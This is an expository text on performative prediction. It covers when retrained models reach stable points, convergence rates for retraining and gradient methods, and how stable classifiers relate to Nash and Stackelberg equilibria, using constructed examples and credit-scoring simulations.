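Suppose next that θ can be any real number, the loss is squared and the outcome is 1 + θ. The best model after deploying θ is then 1 + θ, which never equals θ, so there is no stable model. The loss is strongly convex and the map is 1-sensitive, so the only missing condition is that Θ be bounded.

If we restrict θ to the interval from 0 to 10, a stable model appears at 10. The best unrestricted model on its data is 11, and 10 is the nearest one allowed. Its location reflects the restriction more than the population, because an upper limit of 100 would put the stable model at 100. When a stable model lies on the edge of Θ, it is worth checking whether there was a good reason for that edge.

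### A loss that is not convex

Farina and Perdomo, in their paper on minimal deployments, give an example in which only convexity fails. Models lie between 0 and 1, deploying θ places all the data at z = θ, and a model φ has loss 1 − (φ − z)². The loss falls as φ moves away from θ, so the best model is whichever of 0 and 1 is further from θ, with a tie at θ = 1/2.

The graph of G is closed, but G(1/2) contains only the points 0 and 1. The diagonal passes between them, so no model is stable. The model closest to being stable is 1/2, where switching to the best alternative would still reduce the loss by 1/4.

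### Randomising between models

A decision-maker who faces a jump can get arbitrarily close to stability by randomising. Suppose it draws a model θ from a probability distribution μ, called a mixture, before each prediction, and people respond to the model it has drawn. The mixture is δ-stable if, for every single model φ,

E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, φ)] + δ, for θ drawn from μ.

In the jump example, suppose the decision-maker uses the model 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The outcome is then 0 and 1 equally often. The best single model for these data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, and the mixture's own loss is 0.25505. Moving 0.49 closer to 0.5 makes the difference between the two losses as small as we like.

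Farina and Perdomo prove that an approximately stable mixture exists for any distribution map if the loss is continuous and convex. Against any one rival φ, the decision-maker can use the mixture that always plays φ, and then gains nothing by switching to φ. Sion's minimax theorem then gives a single mixture from which the decision-maker gains almost nothing by switching to any rival. The theorem applies because the gain from switching is linear in the mixture and, for a convex loss, concave in the rival.

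The error may never reach zero. In the jump example, every model has a loss of at least 1/4 on its own data, and models below 1/2 have a loss of more than 1/4. The best single model for a mixture's data has a loss of 1/4 if the outcome is 1 exactly half the time, and a lower loss otherwise. But the outcome can be 1 half the time only if the mixture includes models below 1/2, which push the mixture's own loss above 1/4. So for every mixture, switching to the best single model for its data would lower the loss on that data.

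Randomising over models does not produce stability in the non-convex example. Against a model θ, switching to 0 would reduce the loss by θ² and switching to 1 would reduce it by (1 − θ)². The average of these two reductions is at least 1/4 for every θ, so for any mixture of models, at least one of the switches reduces the expected loss by at least 1/4.

### Contraction and uniqueness

Banach's theorem applies to any function from a closed set to itself that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a constant below 1. Such a function has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining is such a function if the three regularity conditions hold and ρ < 1. The next section derives the distance bound.

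| | Kakutani | Banach |
|---|---|---|
| **Set of models** | convex, closed and bounded | convex and closed |
| **Loss** | convex and continuous | strongly convex and jointly smooth |
| **Distribution map** | ε-sensitive for some finite ε | ε-sensitive with ε < γ/β |
| **Stable models** | at least one | exactly one |
| **RRM** | may not converge | converges |

The following three examples all have squared loss, outcomes that depend linearly on θ, and ρ = 1. If the outcome is 1 + θ and θ can be any real number, there is no stable model, as above. If the outcome is θ, every prediction comes true, so all models are stable. If the outcome is 1 − θ, the only stable model is 1/2, but RRM started at 0 alternates between 1 and 0.

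When ρ is above 1, a bounded set of models may contain several stable ones. In another constructed example, θ lies between −10 and 10 and the outcome is 1 + 2θ, so ρ = 2.

| Stable model | Outcome it produces | Squared error | RRM started nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−10** | −19 | 81 | returns to it |
| **−1** | −1 | 0 | moves away |
| **10** | 21 | 121 | returns to it |

Starting from 0, RRM goes to 1, 3, 7 and then 10, where it stays. The only stable model that predicts correctly is −1, and retraining never reaches it unless it starts there. Without the bounds, −1 is the only stable model, and RRM diverges from every other starting point.

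### When people respond to predictions

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so neither theorem applies directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead uses the fact that common losses are convex in the prediction. The squared error, for instance, is a quadratic function of the network's output. The paper therefore lets the data depend on the prediction function f rather than on its parameters, and measures the distance ‖f − g‖ between two functions by the root mean square difference of their predictions in the population before deployment.

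They make four assumptions:

- The induced distributions satisfy χ²(D(f), D(g)) ≤ ε‖f − g‖². The Pearson χ² divergence is the average squared relative difference between two densities.
- The mean squared difference between two functions' predictions in the original population is at most C times the same quantity in any induced population.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction has length at most M.

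Retraining then multiplies the distance between two prediction functions by at most √(Cε)·M/γ. If this factor is below 1 and the available functions form a convex set that is also closed, as Banach's theorem requires, exactly one prediction function is stable. Several parameter settings may represent it.

Networks of a fixed size do not usually form a convex set, because the average of two networks is generally a larger network. For these networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result. Banach's theorem gives a stable function f* among all measurable functions, which do form a convex set. If networks can approximate the relevant functions to within κ, and 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, RRM with the squared error ends up within a distance of f* proportional to κ. This result does not show that any network is itself stable.

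The χ² condition is also strict. The divergence is infinite if one model produces data where another produces none, which excludes maps that place all the data at a single moving point, like most of those above. Mofakhami and colleagues show that using the earth mover's distance instead would not guarantee convergence, with an example in which RRM cycles however small ε is. The example still has a stable model. Each retraining replaces a number u between 1 and 3 with 3.75/u, which alternates forever between 1.5 and 2.5 if it starts at either, but leaves √3.75, about 1.94, unchanged.

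Their main application is a population in which rejected people try again. A person with features x is rejected with probability f(x) + r, where f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − r. If they are rejected, a fresh random draw from the original population replaces x. The contraction factor is (1 − r)/r for a convex set of functions and twice that for neural networks. Since r is the lowest rejection probability anyone faces, the guarantee applies only if even the strongest applicants are rejected more than half the time for a convex set, or more than two thirds of the time for neural networks. In simulations on credit data with a small two-layer network, RRM converged at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, as the theory predicts.

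### Weaker guarantees without convexity

Existence is easier to prove for first-order stability, which Anagnostides and colleagues consider the natural relaxation for non-convex losses. Suppose Θ is compact and convex, the loss is jointly smooth, and the map is ε-sensitive. Then the gradient ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) varies continuously with θ, so a step of RGD is a continuous function from Θ to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this function has a fixed point, which is a first-order stable model.

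However, as the previous section showed, such a model can locally maximize the loss on its own data. In the example with loss 1 − (φ − z)² and z = θ, every model does.

Li and Wai do not require Θ to be bounded, but their guarantee is approximate. They assume that the loss is smooth and limit how much it can change when the data shift. Stochastic gradient descent then reduces the expected squared length of ∇₂DPR(θ, θ) to a level proportional to ε, or to ε² if the gradients are exact.

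*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) also uses Kakutani's theorem, but for several agents who learn in a shared environment that responds to the policies they deploy. A single potential function tracks what each agent would gain by changing its own policy. The aim is to show that some joint policy maximises this potential in the environment that policy produces. Berge's theorem again gives the closed graph, but Kakutani's theorem also needs the set of maximisers to be convex, which is not guaranteed in games. For example, two drivers may do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, but the policy halfway between these, in which each driver picks a side at random, is worse than either.

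## When does retraining reach a stable classifier?

A navigation app that keeps retraining can settle on a stable prediction or move ever further from it, depending on how strongly drivers react. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues describe a route that attracts drivers when an app predicts a short trip and loses them when it predicts a long one. As a constructed example, suppose the trip takes 30 minutes when the app predicts 30, and each extra minute of predicted time shortens the actual trip by ε minutes. If ε = 0.5 and the app predicts 38 minutes, the trip takes 26. The retrained app then predicts 26, the trip takes 32, and the next trips take 29, 30.5 and 29.75 minutes. If ε = 1.5, the same first prediction leads to trips of 18, 48, 3 and 70.5 minutes. A prediction of 30 is stable in both cases, but retraining approaches it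 only when ε = 0.5.

With the squared loss, the performative strength ρ in this example equals ε. Perdomo and colleagues prove that RRM converges whenever ρ is below 1, for any number of parameters.

### Why retraining contracts

Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-jointly smooth, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Each model θ then has a single best successor G(θ), and the theorem is that for any two models θ and φ

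‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

To prove this, write a = G(θ) and b = G(φ), so that a is the best model on the data θ induces and b is the best on the data φ induces. Averaging over data points preserves strong convexity, so

DPR(θ, a) ≥ DPR(θ, b) + ⟨∇₂DPR(θ, b), a − b⟩ + (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

Because a minimises DPR(θ, ·), strong convexity also gives

DPR(θ, b) ≥ DPR(θ, a) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

Adding the two inequalities cancels the risks and leaves

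⟨∇₂DPR(θ, b), b − a⟩ ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

So on the data θ induces, the loss slopes downward from b towards a, and the slope is steeper the further apart they are. On the data φ induces, b is already the best model, so the loss cannot slope downward from b towards a, and ⟨∇₂DPR(φ, b), b − a⟩ ≤ 0. Subtracting gives

⟨∇₂DPR(θ, b) − ∇₂DPR(φ, b), b − a⟩ ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

Both gradients are evaluated at the same model, b, so they differ only because the data differ. Moving a data point by one unit changes its gradient by at most β. By ε-sensitivity, we can turn D(θ) into D(φ) by moving the data points an average distance of at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the average gradient changes by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. The left-hand side is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖·‖a − b‖, and dividing by γ‖a − b‖ proves the theorem.

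Sensitivity thus limits how far a change in the model shifts the data, smoothness limits how much that shift changes the gradient, and strong convexity limits how far that change moves the next model. The proof uses smoothness only with respect to the data, while smoothness with respect to the model matters for gradient steps.

If ρ < 1, Banach's theorem gives a unique stable model θ*. Setting φ = θ* and applying the bound t times yields

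‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

### How many rounds it takes

To reduce the initial distance to a fraction q, it is enough to retrain log(1/q)/log(1/ρ) times, rounded up.

| ρ | Rounds to reach 1% of the initial distance | Rounds to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 7 | 10 |
| **0.9** | 44 | 66 |
| **0.99** | 459 | 688 |

A bank that retrains monthly would need seven months at ρ = 0.5, but 44 months at ρ = 0.9. The theorem also assumes that applicants respond to a given model in the same way throughout this period, which is much more plausible over seven months than over 44.

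The decision-maker does not know θ*, but can bound the remaining distance from the size of the latest update. By the triangle inequality, ‖θₜ − θ*‖ is at most ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖ + ρ‖θₜ − θ*‖, so

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖/(1 − ρ).

If ρ = 0.9 and retraining changes the model by 0.01, the model before retraining could have been as far as 0.1 from the stable one. Small updates are therefore weak evidence of stability when ρ is close to 1.

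### When the conditions fail

Perdomo and colleagues show that RRM can fail if we drop any one of the conditions. Under squared loss, if the outcome is 1 + εθ and θ has no bounds, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model, 1/(1 − ε), by ε. For ε below 1, this matches the theorem's rate, so no better general rate is possible. For ε above 1, the stable model still exists, but RRM moves away from it. If ε = 1.1, the stable model is −10, and RRM started at −9 is almost 11 units from the stable model after 25 rounds.

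Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even if the data barely react to the model. Recall the linear loss βyθ with outcome y = εθ and θ between −1 and 1. RRM jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is, because a linear loss always has its minimum at an end of the range. If we add a quadratic penalty (γ/2)θ², RRM instead moves θ to −ρθ, or to the nearest end of the range if −ρθ lies outside it. It then converges to the stable model 0 if ρ < 1 and ends up jumping between 1 and −1 if ρ > 1. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity mainly makes optimisation faster, but here it can determine whether retraining converges.

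The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with a kink. With constructed numbers, it is

ℓ(y; θ) = 40·max(−1, yθ) + ½(θ − 1)²,

with outcome y = 0.1θ. RRM started at 2 goes to −5, returns to 2 and repeats this forever, although 0.2 is stable. The kink is only part of the problem. Away from it, the gradient changes by 40 for each unit of y, so ρ would be 4 there.

RRM can still converge when ρ is above 1, because the constants describe the worst case and the data may move in ways that hardly affect the best model. As a constructed example, take the squared loss ½(θ − z)² and let z be 5θ or −5θ with equal probability. This map is 5-sensitive, so ρ = 5. But the mean of z is always 0, so RRM reaches the stable model θ = 0 in one round from any starting point.

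### Gradient steps converge in the same range

For RGD, Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence under a stricter condition. The step size η must be at most 2/(β + γ), and the sensitivity must satisfy

ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

As the step size η approaches zero, the condition becomes ρ < β/(β + γ), and this threshold lies between 1/2 and 1. At the largest permitted step size, the condition becomes ρ < β/(4β + γ), and the threshold is always below 1/4. They left open whether gradient steps really tolerate less feedback than full retraining or whether their proof required a stricter condition than necessary.

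The proof's condition was stricter than necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed later in 2020 that RGD converges for every ρ below 1, with a suitably small constant step, if the stable model is in the interior of Θ. They also showed that the threshold is sharp, because for ρ ≥ 1 there are problems on which RGD fails with any sequence of positive step sizes. In *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao proved convergence for every ρ below 1 without the interior assumption.

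Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the result geometrically. The ideal gradient at θ would use the data that the stable model induces, but RGD has to use the data that θ induces. For an interior stable model, the two gradients differ by at most ρ times the length of the ideal one. The angle between them is therefore at most 30° for ρ = 0.5 and about 64° for ρ = 0.9. It stays below 90° for every ρ under 1, so a small enough step always brings the model closer to θ*.

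A short derivation also gives a rate. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao separate the effect of an update on fixed data from the effect of the data's movement. On fixed data, a gradient step with η ≤ 2/(β + γ) multiplies the distance between two models by at most 1 − ηγ. The movement of the data adds at most ηεβ times that distance, and projecting onto Θ never increases it. The combined factor is

1 − ηγ + ηεβ = 1 − ηγ(1 − ρ),

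which is below 1 exactly when ρ is.

RGD usually needs more deployments than RRM. If β/γ = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the largest step allowed here gives a factor of about 0.990 per round, so the bound takes 463 rounds to fall to 1% of the initial distance, compared with 7 for RRM. For the squared loss, where β = γ, the largest step is a full refit, so the two methods coincide.

Partial updates can also prevent overshooting. In the navigation example with ε = 1.5, full retraining diverges, but if the app moves only halfway from its old prediction to the newly fitted one, its predictions are 38, 28, 30.5 and 29.875. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao observed something similar in a strategic classification simulation when they added a penalty for moving away from the current model. For several penalty strengths, the procedure reached the stable model while RRM oscillated wildly. They had no theoretical explanation,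 but overshooting is a plausible one. Partial updates would not help when the outcome is 1 + 1.1θ, because every step towards the new fit leads away from the stable model.

### Learning from samples

The theorems so far assume that the decision-maker sees the whole distribution D(θₜ). With only samples, the model cannot settle exactly on θ*, but it can stay within a small distance δ of it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove this for RRM if ρ < 1/2 and the data do not have heavy tails. If m is the number of coordinates of a data point and p the permitted probability of failure, round t requires a sample of order

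(1/(εδ))ᵐ · log(t/p).

With probability at least 1 − p, the model gets within δ of θ* after log(‖θ₀ − θ*‖/δ)/(1 − 2ρ) rounds and stays there. While the model is further than δ from θ*, the sampling error may be as large as the shift in the data. This doubles the contraction factor to 2ρ, so the threshold for ρ falls to 1/2.

The exponent m makes the result impractical for most datasets. With ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹ = 2,048. The proof requires the sample to be close to D(θₜ) in earth mover's distance, which takes a very large sample in high dimensions, but RRM and RGD need only a good estimate of the average gradient.

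Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore analyse stochastic gradient descent directly. They assume a bound on the size of the random gradients and prove that greedy deploy converges for every ρ < 1. After k updates, the expected squared distance to θ* is at most of order 1/(γ²(1 − ρ)²k), and this bound has no factor exponential in the dimension. If the other constants stay the same, guaranteeing the same accuracy with this bound takes 25 times as many updates at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.5.

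Each of those updates is also a deployment, which may be expensive for the organisation and disruptive for the people it classifies. Lazy deploy takes about k^α gradient steps between deployments k and k + 1, where the designer chooses α > 0. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and shows how the requirements grow as the tolerated squared distance s shrinks.

| Method | Deployments | Samples |
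|---|---|---|
| **Greedy deploy** | 1/s | 1/s |
| **Lazy deploy, α = 1** | 1/s | slightly more than 1/s² |
| **Lazy deploy, α = 3** | 1/s^(1/3) | slightly more than 1/s^(4/3) |
| **Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's schedules** | log(1/s) | 1/s |

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao thus need very few deployments and not many more samples. Their analysis covers a range of standard algorithms because, when ρ is small, the data's reaction to the model acts like a gradient error that shrinks as the model approaches θ*. The guarantee for accelerated gradient methods, which use momentum, is narrower because it requires ρ to be below roughly (β/γ)^(−1/4), or about 0.32 when β/γ = 100.

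### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested RRM and RGD on 18,357 loan records from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. A simulated bank predicts default by logistic regression on ten features. Applicants can shift three of these features by −εθ, as described earlier: how much of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The bank sees every shifted record in each round, so there is no sampling error.

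A quadratic penalty makes the loss strongly convex, with γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. The features have unit variance, which makes β at least 2.5, so the threshold γ/β is at most about 0.02. Of the sensitivities tried, only ε = 0.01 was below the threshold.

RRM converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. It converged even at some sensitivities above the threshold, where the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues also tracked risk and accuracy from round to round at ε = 80, thousands of times the threshold. In a smaller version with two features, both of which applicants could change, RRM ended close to the performative optimum for a small ε and oscillated for a large one.

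RGD behaved similarly but took longer. None of the sensitivities met the condition in the paper's RGD theorem. But the experiment used the step size η = 2/(β + γ), so the shorter derivation above would cover ε = 0.01 if β is about the same along RGD's path.

Even for ε = 0.01, the comparison with the theory is approximate. Perdomo and colleagues set β, the limit on how fast the gradient changes with the data, to 2. This leaves out a term that grows with the size of the features and the parameters, so the true β may be larger and the threshold lower. The records are real, but the applicants' reactions come from a formula, so the simulation tests the algorithms and doesn't provide evidence about how borrowers behave.

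Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reran the simulation with the bank seeing one record at a time. Greedy deploy did better at ε = 0.001, which is within the range where convergence is guaranteed. At ε = 100, far outside that range, lazy deploy did much better and needed far fewer deployments. They saw the same pattern when estimating the mean of a normal distribution that shifts with the estimate.

### Training on older data

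RRM discards all data from before the latest deployment. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study what happens if the decision-maker keeps this data. In each round, the decision-maker fits a model to a weighted combination of the datasets collected so far, with weights that add up to one.

Whether this helps depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose the navigation app has ε = 0.9 and fits each prediction to the last two rounds equally. In the long run, the distance from 30 minutes shrinks by a factor of about 0.67 per round, instead of 0.9, because averaging dampens the overshooting. But if longer predictions made trips longer by the same amount, averaging would slow convergence, raising the factor to about 0.93.

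Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that for every ρ < 1 there is a problem on which no such weighting of older data brings the distance to the stable model below a constant times (ρ/2)ᵗ. In their example, the stable model has many non-zero coordinates, but each retraining round can make only one more coordinate non-zero, however it weights the old datasets. The coordinates still at zero keep the model at least a certain distance from the stable one.

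The example implies a stronger limit than the theorem. Each coordinate of the stable model is ρ/(2 − ρ) times the previous one, so in high enough dimensions the distance cannot fall faster than (ρ/(2 − ρ))ᵗ. At ρ = 0.9, any weighting needs at least 23 rounds to reach 1% of the initial distance, compared with at most 44 for RRM. More generally, using older data cannot reduce the worst-case number of rounds by more than half.

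Khorsandi and colleagues also report that averaging the last two datasets extends the range of guaranteed convergence. They use the setting of Mofakhami and colleagues, where people respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. In this setting, the contraction factor for RRM is √ε·M/γ, where ε is now measured by χ² divergence and M is a bound on the gradient. Averaging guarantees convergence for factors up to about 1.155, if the population's features change little.

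That range seems too wide for self-reinforcing responses. In a constructed example, the model is a single prediction c between −0.01 and 0.01, the loss is the squared loss ½(c − y)², and the outcome y is 1 or −1 with mean 1.1c. The factor is about 1.11. The proof requires each change in the model to be smaller than the larger of the previous two. But training on the last two datasets makes the next prediction 1.1 times the average of the last two, so the changes eventually grow by about 7% a round. The model moves away from the stable prediction 0 and stops only when it reaches −0.01 or 0.01.

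In credit-scoring experiments, Khorsandi and colleagues compared training on the latest one, two or four datasets, on the latest half, and on all of them. They measured how much a model's loss changed once people had responded to it. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and longer windows brought smaller gains. However, this measure favours methods that change the model slowly, because a small change in loss may mean only that the model has moved little since the last deployment, not that it is close to stability.

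Retraining on all past data has a different guarantee if the decision-maker may randomise. In their paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo assume a strongly convex loss with gradients no longer than M, but make no assumption about the distribution map. In each of T rounds, the decision-maker draws one data point and refits the model to all points so far. Choosing uniformly among the T models then gives a mixture that is stable, on average over the samples, to within

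M²(log T + 1)/(2γT).

This is the first finite-sample guarantee for a form of retraining that does not require exponentially more data in higher dimensions.

In the earlier example with a jump at 1/2, RRM alternates between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past data instead, starting from 0, gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approaches 1/2.

### Neural networks and other non-convex losses

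Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem for neural networks also gives a convergence rate. In the application where rejected applicants try again, the contraction factor is at most 0.86 if the lowest rejection probability r is 0.7, and at most 0.22 if r is 0.9. Retraining therefore reduces the distance to 1% of its initial value within 30 rounds in the first case and 4 in the second, apart from the networks' approximation error. In their experiments, networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units all converged at these values of r.

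Khorsandi and colleagues improve the rate for convex sets of prediction functions. They measure the difference between two functions in the population that one of them induces, rather than in the original population, which removes the constant C from the earlier factor √(Cε)·M/γ. They also give a problem where RRM converges no faster than the new factor allows, so a better rate would need further assumptions.

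When the loss is convex in neither the parameters nor the predictions, Li and Wai guarantee only approximately stationary models, though they do not need ρ to be below 1. In their neural network experiments, greedy deploy reached such models about equally well at every strength of response they tried. They suspect this was because of how they simulated the shift. Lazy deploy did relatively better when the response was stronger, as it had in the convex case.

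### Populations that respond only in part

In practice, some of the data may not depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the data in each round as a mixture in which a share α does not depend on the model and the rest follows D(θ). Changing the model then shifts only the share 1 − α, so the contraction factor for RRM falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. If α = 0.5, a problem with ρ = 1.6 has a factor of 0.8, so RRM converges.

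The unresponsive part may change over time for other reasons, which moves the stable model. Suppose the stable model moves by at most Δ per round and the contraction factor is q. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most q, and the movement then adds at most Δ. In the long run, the distance is therefore at most Δ/(1 − q), which is 5Δ for q = 0.8.

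## In what sense is a stable classifier a Nash equilibrium?

If retraining leaves a bank's model unchanged, the bank cannot improve the model given its applicants' current features. If the applicants also cannot improve their features given the model, nobody gains by changing their own choice alone, so the model and the features form a Nash equilibrium. In strategic classification, the second condition always holds because D(θ) consists of the applicants' best responses to θ.

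### The simultaneous game

Suppose the decision-maker and a large population of agents all choose at the same time. The decision-maker chooses a model θ, and the agents choose new features with the same benefits and costs as before. Labels stay fixed. Let r be the rule that describes what everyone does, so that an agent who starts at x ends up at r(x). The decision-maker's loss is then

L(θ, r) = E[ℓ((r(x), y); θ)], for (x, y) drawn from the population before anyone moves.

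The pair (θ, r) is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if no other model has a lower loss against r, and every agent's r(x) is a best response to θ.

Let B(θ) be the best responses used to construct D(θ). If the agents follow B(θ), the decision-maker faces the distribution D(θ), so

L(φ, B(θ)) = DPR(θ, φ) for every model φ.

Now suppose that θ is stable, and pair it with the responses B(θ). No agent gains by deviating, because B(θ) contains only best responses to θ. The decision-maker does not gain either, since for every φ

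L(θ, B(θ)) = DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) = L(φ, B(θ)).

The pair (θ, B(θ)) is therefore a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose that (θ, r) is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Every r(x) is then a best response to θ. If almost every agent has only one best response, r agrees with B(θ) except for a negligible share of agents, and the two produce the same data. Hence, for every φ,

DPR(θ, θ) = L(θ, r) ≤ L(φ, r) = DPR(θ, φ),

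and θ is stable.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, prove both directions of the equivalence for a different kind of decision problem. Their decision-maker seeks the option with the lowest objective value among those that meet a requirement with a given probability, while a population of identical agents shifts the distribution of outcomes and incurs a penalty for doing so. An option is stable if it solves the decision-maker's problem under the distribution it induces. The proof follows the same steps, so the equivalence does not depend on the decision-maker minimising an average loss.

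### Who moves first

If the decision-maker commits first, as in a Stackelberg game, changing θ to φ also changes the responses from B(θ) to B(φ). The loss from choosing θ is then L(θ, B(θ)) = PR(θ), so Perdomo and colleagues identify the Stackelberg equilibria of strategic classification with the performatively optimal classifiers.

Whether a Stackelberg game or a simultaneous game is the better model depends on what each side knows when it acts. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) study email providers and spammers in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. They consider a Stackelberg game appropriate if spammers can find out about the filter before they write their emails. Assuming that they can is usually pessimistic, because providers do not publish full documentation of their filters. If the provider can add each new wave of spam to its training data and update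 the filter, Brückner and colleagues prefer to model the situation as a simultaneous game played again and again, which is close to what retraining does.

According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Zrnic and colleagues showed in 2021 that the effective order of play depends on how fast each side adapts, and that the usual roles can be reversed. For example, if a bank refits its model every night and applicants need months to change their credit scores, the bank reacts to the applicants.

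### Small agents

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing their features while θ stays fixed. A bank that retrains changes θ, so the equilibrium describes its situation well only if each agent is too small to affect the fitted model. One loan applicant among 100,000 can ignore their influence on next year's threshold, but a spammer who sends a tenth of all email might hold back a trick that works today so that the filter doesn't learn to recognise it.

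In the simultaneous game, Brückner and colleagues treat all senders as a single player who controls every email. They point out that the equilibria would be the same if each email had its own player and all these players shared the same cost function.

### Ties and matching pennies

The second half of the proof assumed that almost nobody is indifferent between two best responses. Jagadeesan and colleagues can justify this for a threshold on a continuous score, because only people at one exact distance from the threshold are indifferent about moving, and their share of the population is zero. Zhu and Han's proof needs a similar assumption because it fixes one best response in advance for each decision, and the agents in a given equilibrium might have chosen a different one.

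The earlier example with a jump shows what can happen otherwise. Its outcome is 0 if the forecast θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower, so no forecast is stable. To turn this into a game, let many people each choose 0 or 1 and receive a payoff equal to the squared distance between their choice and the forecast. They all choose 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. At exactly 1/2 they are indifferent, and the distribution map sets all their choices to 0.

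Suppose half of them choose 1 instead. Nobody can gain by switching, and 1/2 is the forecast with the lowest squared error, so this is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, even though no forecast is stable under the original map. If we changed the map so that people split evenly at 1/2, the forecast 1/2 would become stable. In general, when no model is stable, the game can still have a pure equilibrium, but only one in which people respond differently from what D(θ) assumes.

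If there is only one person instead of many, an even split is impossible and no pure equilibrium remains. The game is then like matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whoever is losing wants to switch, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium. RRM follows the same pattern in the jump example, where it alternates between 1 and 0.

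Matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both players toss their coins. In the forecasting game, only the person needs to randomise, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability while the forecaster always announces 1/2. The forecaster has no reason to randomise because the squared loss is strictly convex, so replacing a random forecast with its average lowers the expected loss on any given data.

A loss that is not convex can give the decision-maker a reason to randomise. In Farina and Perdomo's example, the loss is 1 − (φ − z)² and all the data are at z = θ. We can read this as a game in which people want to be where the model is and the decision-maker wants to be far from them. Suppose the decision-maker picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and people know only the probabilities. If people want to minimise their expected squared distance from the model, they choose 1/2. The models 0 and 1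 are then equally far from 1/2 and no other model is further, so nobody gains by deviating.

Yet, as we saw earlier, no mixture of models is stable in this example. That result assumes that people know which model the decision-maker has drawn when they respond. A bank would be playing the game with hidden draws if it drew a new model for each application after receiving it, but not if it drew one model a year and published it.

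### When the data shift for another reason

The equivalence also requires that people choose their features as a best response. In the first bank example, where a prediction of 20% is stable, borrowers default more often because higher interest rates make loans harder to repay. They do not choose to default in response to the prediction, so the result is not an equilibrium between them and the bank.

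We can still define a game whose equilibria give stable forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) does this for a forecaster who announces probabilities p, after which the true probabilities are f(p). Let S(p, q) be the expected payment for announcing p when the true probabilities are q. If the scoring rule S is strictly proper, then for a given q this payment is highest only at p = q. The paper adds a second player who chooses probabilities q, and calls the result the oracle game. The forecaster receives S(p, q) and the second player receives S(q, f(p)). The second player does best with q = f(p) and the forecaster does best with p = q, so any equilibrium has p = f(p), which means the forecast is stable.

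The same construction works for any distribution map. Let a second player choose a model ψ with loss ‖ψ − θ‖², and let the decision-maker choose θ with loss DPR(ψ, θ). The second player's best response is always to copy θ, so θ is part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is stable. Anagnostides and colleagues match stable models with Nash equilibria for performative prediction in general, but their match may be just this construction.

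This notion of equilibrium is weaker than the one in strategic classification, where a Nash equilibrium implies that no applicant could do better with other features. In the oracle game, the second player represents how the world reacts, so we can't infer from the equilibrium whether the borrowers could have done better.

### A range of equilibria

A constructed example with fully strategic agents shows how many stable classifiers there can be. Applicants' scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with score x is qualified with probability x. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 4|x − x′| by changing their score from x to x′, so nobody changes their score by more than 0.25. The bank accepts everyone at or above a threshold θ and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If nobody could change their score, the best threshold would be 0.5.

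If the bank uses a threshold θ of at least 0.25, everyone who starts less than 0.25 below it moves up to exactly θ, leaving the range just below it empty. To see whether θ is stable, we compare it with other thresholds on the resulting data.

- A slightly higher threshold rejects the crowd. Its members are qualified with an average probability of θ − 0.125, so rejecting them reduces errors if θ is below 0.625.
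- A threshold in the empty range leads to the same decisions as θ.
- A threshold below θ − 0.25 accepts some people who did not move. This reduces errors if any of them have scores above 0.5, which is the case if θ is above 0.75.

The stable thresholds are therefore those from 0.625 to 0.75. Each of them is a Nash equilibrium when paired with the applicants' responses.

The Stackelberg choice is the threshold with the lowest error after people have responded. The bank ends up accepting everyone who started at θ − 0.25 or above, which gives an error rate of 0.25 + (θ − 0.75)². This is lowest at θ = 0.75, so the best threshold for a bank that moves first is also the highest stable one.

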